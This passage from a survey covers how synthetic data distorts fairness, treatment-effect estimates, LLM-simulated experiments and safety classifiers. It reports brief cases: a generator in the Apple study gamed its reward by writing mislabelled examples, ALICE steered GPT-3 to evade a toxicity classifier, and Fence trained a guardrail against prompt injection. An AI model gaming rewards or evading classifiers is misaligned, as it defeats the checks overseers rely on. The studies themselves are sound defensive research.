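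The researchers also used artificial data to separate the causes of error. Shrinking a group raised its error with every method. Giving it a more complex pattern of links raised its error when the generator was too simple to represent that pattern, and the two effects added up. A minority whose columns relate to each other differently from the majority's is therefore at particular risk.

Noise can also change the size of groups. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, found that PrivBayes, a private Bayesian network, made small groups larger, while PATE-GAN, a private adversarial network, shrank or nearly eliminated them. PrivBayes replaces negative noisy counts with zero, so only positive errors remain in empty cells and their average count rises above zero. With Laplace noise of scale 10, each empty cell gains five invented people on average, so a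 thousand empty cells gain about 5,000.

Classifiers trained on the generated data generally lost more accuracy on minorities, whether the generator had increased or reduced their share of the rows. Ganev and colleagues had also balanced the real data so that sex was unrelated to income in one table and to length of hospital stay in another. Under strong privacy (ε = 0.1 and below), PATE-GAN's data linked sex to the outcome in both.

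## Treatment effects in generated patients and generated participants

Private generators lose relationships within small groups first, and the patients who receive an unusual drug are often a small group. Many users of medical data care most about the drug's effect on those patients, which a generator can get wrong while reproducing almost everything else in the table.

### What a treatment effect is

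A *treatment* is anything someone could apply or withhold, such as a drug, a training course or a higher price. *Covariates* are facts about each person from before the treatment, such as age or the severity of an illness. The *average treatment effect* is the difference between the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment and the mean outcome if no one did.

Suppose a hospital has 200 patients:

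| | Severe illness | Mild illness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Share who get the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 50% | 90% |
| Recovery rate without it | 30% | 70% |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, so its average effect is 20 points. But doctors mostly give it to severely ill patients, so only 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated ones. To find the effect, an analyst has to compare patients with the same covariates and then average the differences.

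The *propensity* is the probability that a patient with given covariates gets the treatment, here 80% or 20%. *Overlap* means that every patient's propensity is above 0 and below 1. If doctors never gave the drug to mildly ill patients, the data could not show how the drug affects them.

### How a low prediction loss can hide a wrong effect

A common check on synthetic data is whether a model trained on them accurately predicts real people's outcomes. In *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, Xu (2026) worked out how much an error in the treatment effect adds to the average squared prediction error.

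Take patients who have the same covariates and therefore the same propensity, *p*. Suppose a model's average outcome for them is off by *m* and its treatment effect is off by *t*. Its predictions are then off by *m* + (1 − *p*)*t* for treated patients and by *m* − *pt* for untreated ones. Squaring these errors and weighting them by the share of patients in each group gives

*p* × (*m* + (1 − *p*)*t*)² + (1 − *p*) × (*m* − *pt*)² = *m*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*t*².

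The error in the average outcome has a weight of 1, while the error in the effect has a weight of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4.

If a model gets the average outcome right but the treatment effect wrong by 0.4, the error adds 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 to the squared-error loss when half the patients are treated, but only 0.0475 × 0.16 = 0.0076 when 5% are. With 5% treated, the predictions are off by 0.38 for treated patients but by only 0.02 for untreated patients, who outnumber them 19 to 1. Even a perfect model of a yes/no outcome with a 50% rate has a squared error of 0.25 from chance variation alone.

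Generating whole rows dilutes the effect further. If the training loss weights the outcome and each of 20 covariates equally, the outcome accounts for only 1/21 of the loss, so the generator can reach a low loss by reproducing the covariates well.

A low enough loss would still guarantee a nearly correct effect, provided there is overlap. But how low it has to be depends on *p*, and a loss that looks good by ordinary standards may not be low enough.

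### A generator that exaggerated the effect

Xu tested several generators on artificial populations with known treatment effects. The main population had six covariates, a randomly assigned treatment and a yes/no outcome, and the effect varied with the covariates in a complicated way. The generators learned from 1,000 rows. One was GReaT, which writes table rows as sentences, here with the small language model GPT-2.

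A predictor trained on GReaT's data did well on real rows, but two standard methods overestimated the average treatment effect when applied to the generated data. The true effect was 0.418. *Inverse probability weighting* gave 0.475, which is 14% too high, and *targeted maximum likelihood estimation* gave 0.510, which is 22% too high. Inverse probability weighting compares treated and untreated patients after giving more weight to those whose treatment status was unlikely given their covariates. Targeted maximum likelihood estimation starts from a model that predicts outcomes and adjusts it using each patient's probability of being treated given their covariates.

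Poor overlap cannot explain these errors. A random half of the people in the original data got the treatment, so the weight *p*(1 − *p*) was at its maximum of a quarter for everyone. The dilution across columns may have contributed, but the experiment did not isolate a cause.

Xu's remedy is a *hybrid* method that models the treatment and outcome separately from the covariates:

1. Train a generator on the covariates alone and use it to create new people.
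2. On the real data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment.
3. Assign a treatment to each generated person, using either propensities estimated from the real data or a coin toss.
4. Generate each person's outcome from the outcome model.

The table shows the typical error in the main test's effect estimates, calculated as the square root of Xu's mean squared errors. *Outcome regression* predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment and averages the differences.

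| | Inverse probability weighting | Outcome regression | Targeted maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT, whole rows | 0.069 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| GReaT, hybrid | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| CTGAN, whole rows | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.450 |
| CTGAN, hybrid | 0.107 | 0.140 | 0.093 |

When CTGAN, an adversarial network, generated whole rows, the error in the estimated treatment effect was about as large as the effect itself. The hybrid method removed most of that error. With GReaT, the hybrid method greatly reduced the error for two of the estimation methods but hardly at all for outcome regression. These figures come from only five repetitions.

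The hybrid method sometimes did worse. In a test with 20 covariates, poor overlap and a simple treatment effect, whole rows generated by GReaT gave an error of 0.033 with outcome regression, compared with 0.061 for the hybrid. With targeted maximum likelihood, the errors were 0.022 and 0.061. Xu concludes that the hybrid helps most when the effect is hard to learn. When the effect is easy to learn, the separate outcome model may add errors of its own.

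The choice of generation method also made a large difference on real data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. With inverse probability weighting, the estimated average effect on a blood-cell count was −3.2 using rows generated whole by GReaT and −20.5 using the hybrid data. The hybrid data were better for predicting the count, but the true effect is unknown, so this test cannot show which estimate is closer.

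A related experiment shows that generated patients cannot replace missing information about outcomes. In samples of 200 people, Xu paired those who had a very high or low probability of treatment with similar generated people to balance the treatment groups. With a good separate outcome model, this cut the typical error of inverse probability weighting from 0.091 to 0.032. When the outcome model was trained only on the same 200 people, the error rose to 0.140.

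### Scores that covariates dominate

Amad and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method, STEAM, and a way to evaluate its results. They started from their proof that covariates come to dominate a score for a whole table.

The proof concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the covariates are independent of each other, the divergence between a real and a generated table is the sum of one term for each covariate, one for the treatment given the covariates, and one for the outcome given both.

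Suppose two generators each have an error of 0.01 on every covariate and 0.01 on the treatment. The first has an error of 0.02 on the outcome and the second has 0.10. With five covariates, their total errors are 0.08 and 0.16, so the second looks twice as bad. With 100 covariates, the totals are 1.03 and 1.11, so the two generators look almost equally accurate.

The problem can appear with far fewer covariates. Amad and colleagues generated four versions of a table with ten covariates, using the correct distributions for the covariates and treatment but a different outcome model for each version. The Wasserstein distance from the real data was 0.002 for all four. The version with the most accurate treatment effects had an error of 0.53 in the effects for individual patients and scored 0.979 on a measure based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, where higher is better. The least accurate version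 scored 0.990, even though its error was 1.28.

A table can get a moderate score even if it can't be used to estimate a treatment effect. Amad and colleagues generated one in which nobody received the treatment, and it got 0.69 on a divergence score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. A table that wrongly showed the treatment having no influence on the outcome got 0.84. A structural-fidelity score would detect that missing link, but not a link of the wrong strength.

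### STEAM's three requirements

Amad and colleagues argue that synthetic data for studying treatments should preserve three things, and they propose a separate measure for each:

- *The covariates*: which kinds of patients there are. One measure checks that the generated patients are realistic, and another that they cover the full range of real ones.
- *The treatment assignment*: who gets the treatment. The measure compares propensities estimated from the real and generated data.
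- *The outcomes*: what happens to each kind of patient with and without the treatment. The measure compares the effects that the same estimation methods find for individual patients in the real and generated data.

Together these three determine the joint distribution, so a generator that gets them all right has reproduced the data. Measuring them separately prevents the covariates from dominating the result and hiding errors in the other two.

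STEAM generates the data in the same order. Any tabular generator can supply the covariates. A logistic regression then assigns treatments, and a third model produces outcomes. Unlike generators built around a full causal graph, STEAM only requires the user to know which columns are the treatment and the outcome, and that the covariates come before both.

Amad and colleagues compared five ordinary generators with STEAM versions that used the same generators for the covariates. They tested them on the ACTG 175 trial and two datasets with real covariates and simulated outcomes. STEAM hardly changed the quality of the covariates, but it usually reproduced treatment assignment and individual effects more accurately. It typically cut the error in individual effects by 25–30% on ACTG 175, for example from 0.58 to 0.42, and by 40–50% on ACIC, one of the datasets with simulated outcomes. TabDDPM's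 score for treatment assignment on ACTG 175 rose from 0.81 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

STEAM also did better than two generators built on causal graphs. On ACIC, its error in individual effects was 2.4, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two. The true graph was unknown, so those generators had to use graphs discovered by an algorithm. Discovered graphs also caused trouble for TabPFN and TabSCM. In further tests on artificial data, STEAM's advantage over TabDDPM grew as the researchers added covariates or made the treatment effect depend on more of them.

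These results depend on the outcome model. STEAM used an *S-learner*, a single model that takes the treatment as one more input. In the test with four versions of the same table, the version produced by an S-learner had the least accurate treatment effects. A single model can learn to ignore the treatment when other inputs predict the outcome better, and generating the columns in the right order does not correct this.

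Xu disagrees with Amad and colleagues about whether generated data should preserve the real treatment assignment. Xu sometimes replaces it with a coin toss, which makes the average effect easier to estimate without changing its true value. Amad and colleagues want to keep the real assignment because some analysts study how doctors prescribe. They add that doctors often withhold a treatment from certain patients because it is unsafe for them, and that inaccurate data could encourage its use in those patients. A coin toss would suit an analyst who only wants the average effect, as long as the data come with a warning that the treatment decisions are artificial.

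### Penalising errors in the effect

A third approach keeps a single generator for whole rows but changes how it is trained. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (Tao, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents one such method, motivated by a proof that a generated distribution can be arbitrarily close to the real one and still have a badly wrong treatment effect.

In one example, a fraction ε of people get a treatment that does nothing. The generated data are identical to the real data except that the treatment adds a fixed amount, Δ, to the outcome. Only the treated people's outcomes differ, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ε. If 1% of people get the treatment, the distance is at most 0.01, however large Δ is.

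Their method adds a penalty to TabDDPM's training:

1. At intervals during training, the generator produces several complete datasets.
2. CausalPFN, a neural network trained to estimate treatment effects, gives a range of plausible average effects for each dataset and for the real data.
3. The penalty for each dataset is the Wasserstein distance between its range and the real one.
4. The training step makes datasets with a large penalty less likely and datasets with a small one more likely.

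This resembles reinforcement learning, and it works even though nobody can trace the penalty back through the estimation step to individual rows.

Tao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets with 30 covariates and randomly assigned treatment:

| | True effect | Error, TabDDPM | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear outcomes | −2 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Nonlinear outcomes | 1 | 0.233 | 0.086 |
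| Effects that vary between people | 1.55 | 0.136 | 0.081 |

The improvement in the treatment effect sometimes came with larger errors in other relationships. With nonlinear outcomes, the overall error in the correlations rose from 3.6 to 6.4, so a check on correlations alone would have favoured the version with the less accurate treatment effect.

The gains were smaller on more realistic data. On IHDP, which combines data on premature infants with simulated outcomes, the penalty reduced the distance between the real and generated ranges by 27%, from 0.133 to 0.097. But TabSyn, another diffusion model, reached 0.056 without any penalty. On a trial of aspirin in 19,408 stroke patients, the penalty reduced the distance by 23% and put TabDDPM slightly ahead of TabSyn.

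CausalPFN supplied both the penalty and the final evaluation, so part of the gain could reflect the generator adapting to that method. The penalty also targets only the average effect, and as Amad and colleagues point out, data can have the right average effect but the wrong effect for every kind of patient. For example, if a drug helps half the patients by 30 points and the rest by 10, data in which it helps everyone by 20 would incur almost no penalty.

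### Unstated details in simulated experiments

Researchers also use language models to simulate experiments on people. They describe one version of a message, price or policy in some prompts and another version in others, then compare the answers. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that, unlike a normal randomised experiment, this method does not guarantee that the two groups differ only in the treatment.

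A real shopper remembers the same past prices whichever price a researcher shows, but a model infers a simulated shopper's entire past from the prompt. If the prompt gives a high price for a bottle of cola, the model may infer an expensive shop where other drinks also cost more, so changing the price may also change the shop.

Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They first asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details missing from the prompt. As the stated price rose, the model also gave a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and more days until the product expired.

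Gui and Toubia then asked simulated customers and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product. The Americans said yes less often as the price rose, but the simulated customers said yes most often at middling prices. The simulated customers still did so when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

They attribute this to an ambiguous prompt, which could be about what a customer does when a researcher sets the price to $6 or what customers do when the price happens to be $6. These questions have different answers because the first is about an intervention and the second about an observation. A model that always gives the same response to the same prompt must get one of them wrong, however capable it is. Since models learn mainly from observational data, they may well answer the second.

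### Adding details or describing the experiment

Adding the missing demographic facts to the prompt improved the simulated demand curves but did not fix them. When Gui and Toubia also specified the competitor's price for Coca-Cola, simulated customers bought the product whenever it cost no more than the competitor's and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive for simulated ones. Similarly, a single fact in a persona can dominate a simulated person's opinions.

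Gui and Toubia started with 14 demographic facts about each simulated customer and added others, such as attitudes to risk and personality scores, until they had 30. As they added facts, the error in purchase rates fell at first and then rose. A covariate in the prompt can influence the simulated customer's choice, whereas in an ordinary analysis a researcher can adjust for it after people have made their choices.

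Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experiment to the model instead. Their improved prompt gives the range of prices and states that the price is random and that the customer sees only one. This reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. The table shows the average error in the purchase probability for GPT-4o-mini. For the last two rows, they fine-tuned the model on their survey and tested it on kinds of products that were not in the fine-tuning data.

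| | Original prompt | Prompt that describes the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuned on the survey and Amazon purchase records | 0.233 | 0.120 |

The Amazon records contain purchases but not decisions against buying, so they are misleading about the effect of price. Describing the experiment seems to have helped the model separate these records from the survey data.

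The original prompt told the model to be a customer, while the improved one told it to be an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may therefore come from this change of role. Without fine-tuning, the better prompt still left an average error of 40 percentage points, so human data helped much more than rewording did.

### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

If no one has run the real experiment, a researcher can only check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check is useful. They simulated a real experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a measure of action, all on scales from 0 to 100.

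Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, with average errors of 24–26 points compared with 23–24 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, while the regressions' were off by a little over 4.

A treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so the accuracy of a simulated effect depends on whether the errors in the two groups cancel. A simulation that overstates belief by 10 points both with and without a message gets the effect exactly right. One that overstates belief by 3 points with the message and understates it by 3 points without has more accurate averages, but its effect is off by 6 points.

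Choosing a prompt for its realism made the estimated treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running the experiment. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included real answers from similar people, but it increased the error in the effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points. Another prompt told the model to reason from a psychological theory about values, beliefs and norms. It reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher looking for realistic answers would not reliably have chosen it.

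Actions were the hardest outcome to predict. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers, it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. The theory-based prompt gave the most accurate treatment effects but the least accurate correlation between belief and action.

Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the expected direction, but the effects on action showed no consistent pattern. Telling the model that attitudes and actions are only loosely related did not reliably help. The models therefore seem to lack information about what makes people act, as well as overstate the link between attitudes and action. All three models are old and small, so newer ones may do better.

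### Predicted effects that are too large

Larger comparisons are more favourable, at least for ranking effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Its predictions of 476 treatment effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions and gender, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

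But GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the real ones, the economist Steve Bickley notes in a commentary on the version of the 70-experiment study that later appeared in *Nature*. Correlation does not detect this error. If the real effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 4 points and the predicted ones are 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1.

A researcher could still use such predictions to choose the most promising of ten messages, but not to plan the size of a study. As in the example of partisan hostility, an inflated effect makes the planned sample too small. If the predicted effect is twice the true one, the planned sample will be a quarter of the size needed.

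Too little variation between simulated people can explain some of the exaggeration. Researchers often report *Cohen's d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Suppose a message raises support by 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, so *d* is 0.2. If a model reproduces the 5-point increase but its simulated people have a standard deviation of only 10, *d* rises to 0.5.

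*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) attributes the results of standard models to training that makes simulated participants too similar. It introduces Chiron, a model that keeps more of the variation. On 15 studies held out from its training, Chiron's average error in effect size (*d*) was 0.22, compared with 0.80 to 3.90 for several leading general-purpose models. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.87, and the other models' at 0.54 to 0.70.

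Variation is only part of the explanation, because Chiron's higher correlation means that it also ranked the effects better. Models in the climate experiment also overstated some effects on attitudes, even though those effects were measured in points and so did not depend on the standard deviation. A researcher could shrink all the predicted effects by the same factor, much as Robinson did with inflated correlations, but would need results from similar human experiments to choose the factor.

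Models are also worse at predicting how an effect differs between conditions or groups. *The AI interviewer* describes how Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the size or direction of an effect depends on another factor. A simulation could therefore correctly predict that a health campaign works on average but be wrong about whether it works better for young or old people.

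## Toxicity filters and guardrails trained on generated text

Errors in relationships also affect software trained on generated data. A *toxicity filter* is a classifier that flags abusive posts. A *guardrail* checks messages to or from a chatbot and blocks those that break the rules. Developers often train both on generated text because real violations are scarce and real conversations are private. The main danger is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in real traffic.

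### When a mention becomes a warning sign

Suppose a website has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are toxic and 2,000 mention a particular minority group. Both of these datasets fit that description:

| | Toxic, with a mention | Toxic, no mention | Harmless, with a mention | Harmless, no mention | Toxic share with a mention | Toxic share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 300 | 700 | 1,700 | 7,300 | 15% | 8.75% |
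| Second dataset | 800 | 200 | 1,200 | 7,800 | 40% | 2.5% |

The two datasets have identical marginals, but a mention multiplies the odds that a post is toxic by 1.8 in the first and by 26 in the second.

A logistic regression measures each feature's contribution in *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds). A mention of the group contributes 0.61 in the first dataset and 3.26 in the second. If the first is real traffic and the second is the training data, the classifier adds about 2.65 log-odds too much to every harmless post that mentions the group. Its starting point for all posts is also 1.32 too low, so posts that mention the group score 1.33 too high overall and all other posts score 1.32 too low.

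If an angry tone doubles the odds of toxicity whether or not a post mentions the group, the correct probability of toxicity for an angry post that mentions it is 26%. The classifier gives 57%, so at a threshold of 50% it flags such a post even when it is harmless. For an angry post that doesn't mention the group, the correct probability is 16% and the classifier gives 5%. The classifier therefore raises more false alarms about the group and misses more toxic posts about anything else.

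### ToxiGen

Human-written datasets often contain this error because people collect them from platforms where minorities are frequent targets. In one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic. To break the link between group mentions and toxicity, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Each group has roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements, so the group a statement mentions gives almost no information about its label.

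For each group, the researchers collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences from blogs and news articles, and a set of subtly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They gave GPT-3 either harmless or toxic examples and had it write another similar sentence, then added the best results to the examples. Because 98% of the statements contain no profanity, a classifier cannot rely on swear words alone.

They produced about 14,000 of the statements with a method called ALICE, which sets GPT-3 against an existing toxicity classifier. At each step it scores possible next words by

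0.5 × log(probability of the word according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log(probability of the wrong label according to the classifier).

After toxic examples, the method favours words that make the text look harmless to the classifier, and after harmless examples it does the reverse.

Three annotators rated each of 792 statements, and the majority thought a human had written it in 90.5% of cases. Training two existing classifiers on ToxiGen helped them recognise toxicity in human-written text. The results below are AUCs, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance.

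| Test data | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The gains on human-written text are much smaller than those on ToxiGen's own test set, so part of what the classifiers learned probably applies only to text that GPT-3 wrote in this way. Because AUC combines all groups and both kinds of error, it does not show whether the classifiers flagged fewer harmless posts about minorities, which was the original problem.

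### What the balance left skewed

ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts, which GPT-3 did not always follow. In a check of 250 statements, annotators agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the toxic labels on text generated without ALICE. With ALICE, agreement with the toxic labels fell to 40%. A set generated without ALICE and labelled half toxic is therefore only about a third toxic. The mislabelled statements are mostly mild remarks about a minority group that are labelled "toxic", and such examples teach a classifier to treat mentions of the group as a sign of toxicity.

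Later papers that used the data reached similar conclusions. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), which relabelled several toxicity datasets, found ToxiGen's labels "particularly noisy" for this reason. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) started with about 10,000 statements that people had rated and kept only the 6,541 where all annotators agreed on which group the statement was about. It also notes that the harmless statements are neutral or favourable towards the group but do not necessarily counter stereotypes. A classifier could therefore learn to label anything negative near a group's name as toxic, including a complaint about discrimination.

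Toxic and harmless statements also differ in length, but the direction depends on the group. Across all 13 groups, harmless statements average 90 characters and toxic ones 87. Toxic statements about women, however, are on average 17 characters longer than harmless ones, while toxic statements about Asian people are 16 characters shorter. These gaps are almost half a standard deviation. Balancing labels across groups removed the link between group and label but left a three-way link between group, length and label, which a flexible classifier can exploit.

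### PersonaHate

A dataset from November 2026 avoids labels based on prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, built it in four steps:

1. Collect 457,000 personas. GPT-4o inferred just over half of them from hateful posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the rest came from a general collection.
2. Select 2,285 personas that differ as much as possible, and have eight language models write a positive and a negative monologue by each one about each of 34 identity groups.
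3. Have six judges, four language models and two moderation tools, read each text. It counts as hate if at least four say so.
4. Sample equal numbers of hateful and other texts within each group.

This produced 791,283 texts and a balanced training set of 67,452. In a sample of 400, the judges' label matched the majority label from three human annotators 87% of the time.

The data are balanced by group and label but not by generator. Commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini seldom wrote text the judges considered hateful. By the published rates, the three commercial models wrote about 5% of the hateful texts in the full collection but 23% of the others. Their style therefore predicts the harmless label, and the final sampling step does not remove this link.

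Zhang and colleagues tested the data on four outside benchmarks. One of them, HateBenchSet, is itself generated, so it may share quirks with the training data. This table separates it from the three human-written benchmarks. The scores are F1, here in percent, before and after further training on PersonaHate:

| Existing model | Generated benchmark, before | After | Human-written benchmarks (average), before | After |
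|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 85.8 | 68.2 | 75.9 |

The first four models were already hate speech or toxicity detectors. They improved by 4 to 11 points on generated text but by at most 2 on human writing, where one got slightly worse. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained almost 8 points on both. PersonaHate thus seems to be a good substitute for human-written training data when a model has had none, but adds little for models already trained on it.

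Training on texts about many groups helped more than concentrating on weak ones. For 12 groups that a small model handled badly, training on about 2,000 texts about the group raised average F1 from 28 to 56. Training on the full set raised it to 80 and gave better results for every group. The full set is over 30 times larger, so size could explain much of the difference. But when the training set was fixed at 10,000 texts, going from five groups to 34 still raised average F1 from 72.4 to 74.7, and going from one generator to eight raised it to 76.4.

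All the group results come from the generated benchmark. F1 also combines misses with false alarms, so a higher score for a group does not necessarily mean that the classifier flags fewer harmless posts about it.

### A guardrail for health advice

Generated text can be more realistic training data than human-written text when the classifier will be used on a model's output. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained a guardrail at IBM to detect health advice in chatbot replies. The available training data was written by people and came from medical papers, online health forums and product suggestions. For each text, the researchers had a language model write a question the text might answer, then answer that question. The resulting text covers similar subjects in the style of a chatbot.

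The new text may no longer contain advice, so it needs a new label. An existing classifier sorted the texts, an algorithm grouped similar ones into clusters, and a person labelled only the text at the centre of each cluster. The whole cluster received that label. In spot checks, 87.5% to 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the dataset.

Cheng and colleagues tested the guardrail on a benchmark of 402 texts, 60% of them advice, and on 5,000 real production samples. The false-alarm rate in production was 3.88% after training on the academic datasets and 2.46% after training on generated data. The published rates imply these counts:

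| Training data | Accuracy on the benchmark | False alarms in production | Advice missed, out of 8 | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic datasets | 81.3% | 194 | 1 | 3% |
| Generated text | 82.1% | 123 | 0 | 6% |
| Academic health texts and generated texts on other subjects | 75.6% | 35 | 3 | 12.5% |
| The previous mixture, then more generated health texts | 85.3% | 143 | 0 | 5% |

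Generated data probably has an advantage because production traffic is also model output. A classifier trained on forum posts and medical abstracts has had no examples of a chatbot's general answers and may mistake their helpful tone for advice. But the rewriting also removed the advice from many examples. Only 18% of the texts generated from one dataset's advice examples still contained advice, and 54% of those from another. A classifier trained on fewer positive examples tends to flag less text, so style may not fully explain the advantage.

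Only eight of the 5,000 production samples contained health advice, which makes the error rate misleading. A guardrail that never flagged anything would make eight mistakes and be 99.84% accurate, better than all four guardrails in the table. The third guardrail had by far the lowest error rate, at 0.76%, but missed three of the eight cases. Eight cases are also too few to measure the miss rate, since a guardrail that misses 30% of health advice would still catch all eight about 6% of the time.

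The rarity of advice also affects how useful an alarm is. If half of all texts contained advice, about 98% of the alarms from the guardrail trained on generated text would be correct, but in production only 6% were. Rarity also helps explain why the third guardrail was the worst on the benchmark yet made the fewest errors in production. It tended not to raise alarms, which leads to many missed cases when 60% of texts are advice but few when only 0.16% are.

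Accuracy on balanced tests also doesn't show whether a model's errors are mostly false alarms or missed harms. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harms outside their stated scope.

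### Making generated text resemble real traffic

Developers who need examples of what users send, instead of what models reply, have to make generated text look human. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, did this for two applications at JPMorgan Chase: a search engine for financial reports that runs on a language model, and a chatbot that answers common questions about a cash-management product. The search engine's guardrail had to catch *prompt injection*, text meant to override a model's instructions, and the chatbot's had to catch questions off the permitted topic. The method has three parts:

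1. A *generator*, which is a language model, writes unsafe queries from a description of the rule and some real, safe queries.
2. A *discriminator*, a second language model, sees one real and one generated query, guesses which is real and explains the guess.
3. An *optimiser* uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, removing features that gave the generated text away.

The loop repeats until the prompt stops improving. Lakara and colleagues then trained a small model on the results and tested it on real queries that people had labelled. They compared it with the same model trained on the output of a single pass. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries:

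| | Single pass | Full loop |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 |

For off-topic questions, accuracy rose only from 73% to 76%. Labeling every query safe would have given 77% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.44, so the single-pass guardrail was hardly better than having no guardrail.

The loop probably helps because every unsafe training example was generated and every safe one was real. Anything typical of generated text, such as perfect grammar, then predicts the unsafe label. A validation set with the same composition cannot reveal the problem. Classifiers that read a model's internal activations can pick up the same kind of shortcut. When the researchers let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt too, the discriminator drifted from classifying by style to classifying by harmful content, since both separated real from generated text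 equally well, so they had to keep its prompt fixed.

Selecting text by difficulty is riskier than selecting it by realism. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning at Apple to reward a generator for examples that were hard for a small guardrail to classify. The generator soon earned high rewards by writing unsafe text where the label called for safe text, and vice versa, which produced examples that were hard only because their labels were wrong.

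A simpler version worked better. The researchers dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable errors, fine-tuned the generator on the remaining hard ones, and trained the guardrail on 10,000 new texts. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot queries, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, rose from 0.74 to 0.78. But F1 at the chosen threshold fell from 0.69 to 0.57. The guardrail ranked queries better but needed a new threshold, and setting one requires real examples.

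### Malware records

Training a classifier can go badly when only one class is generated, as Rollinson and Polatidis (2025) found in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to write table rows describing malicious apps, with columns for permissions and system calls. They then trained five kinds of classifier on real harmless apps and malware that was real, generated, or a mixture of both.

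Classifiers trained on real malware were at least 97% accurate for all three malware families, where chance is 50%. Those trained on generated malware alone were 80–89% accurate for Airpush, 58–74% for BankBot and 50–57% for Locker, a type of ransomware. The Locker classifiers raised few false alarms but detected only 0.8–18% of the real malware, because they had learned to recognise generated malware, which the real malware did not resemble.

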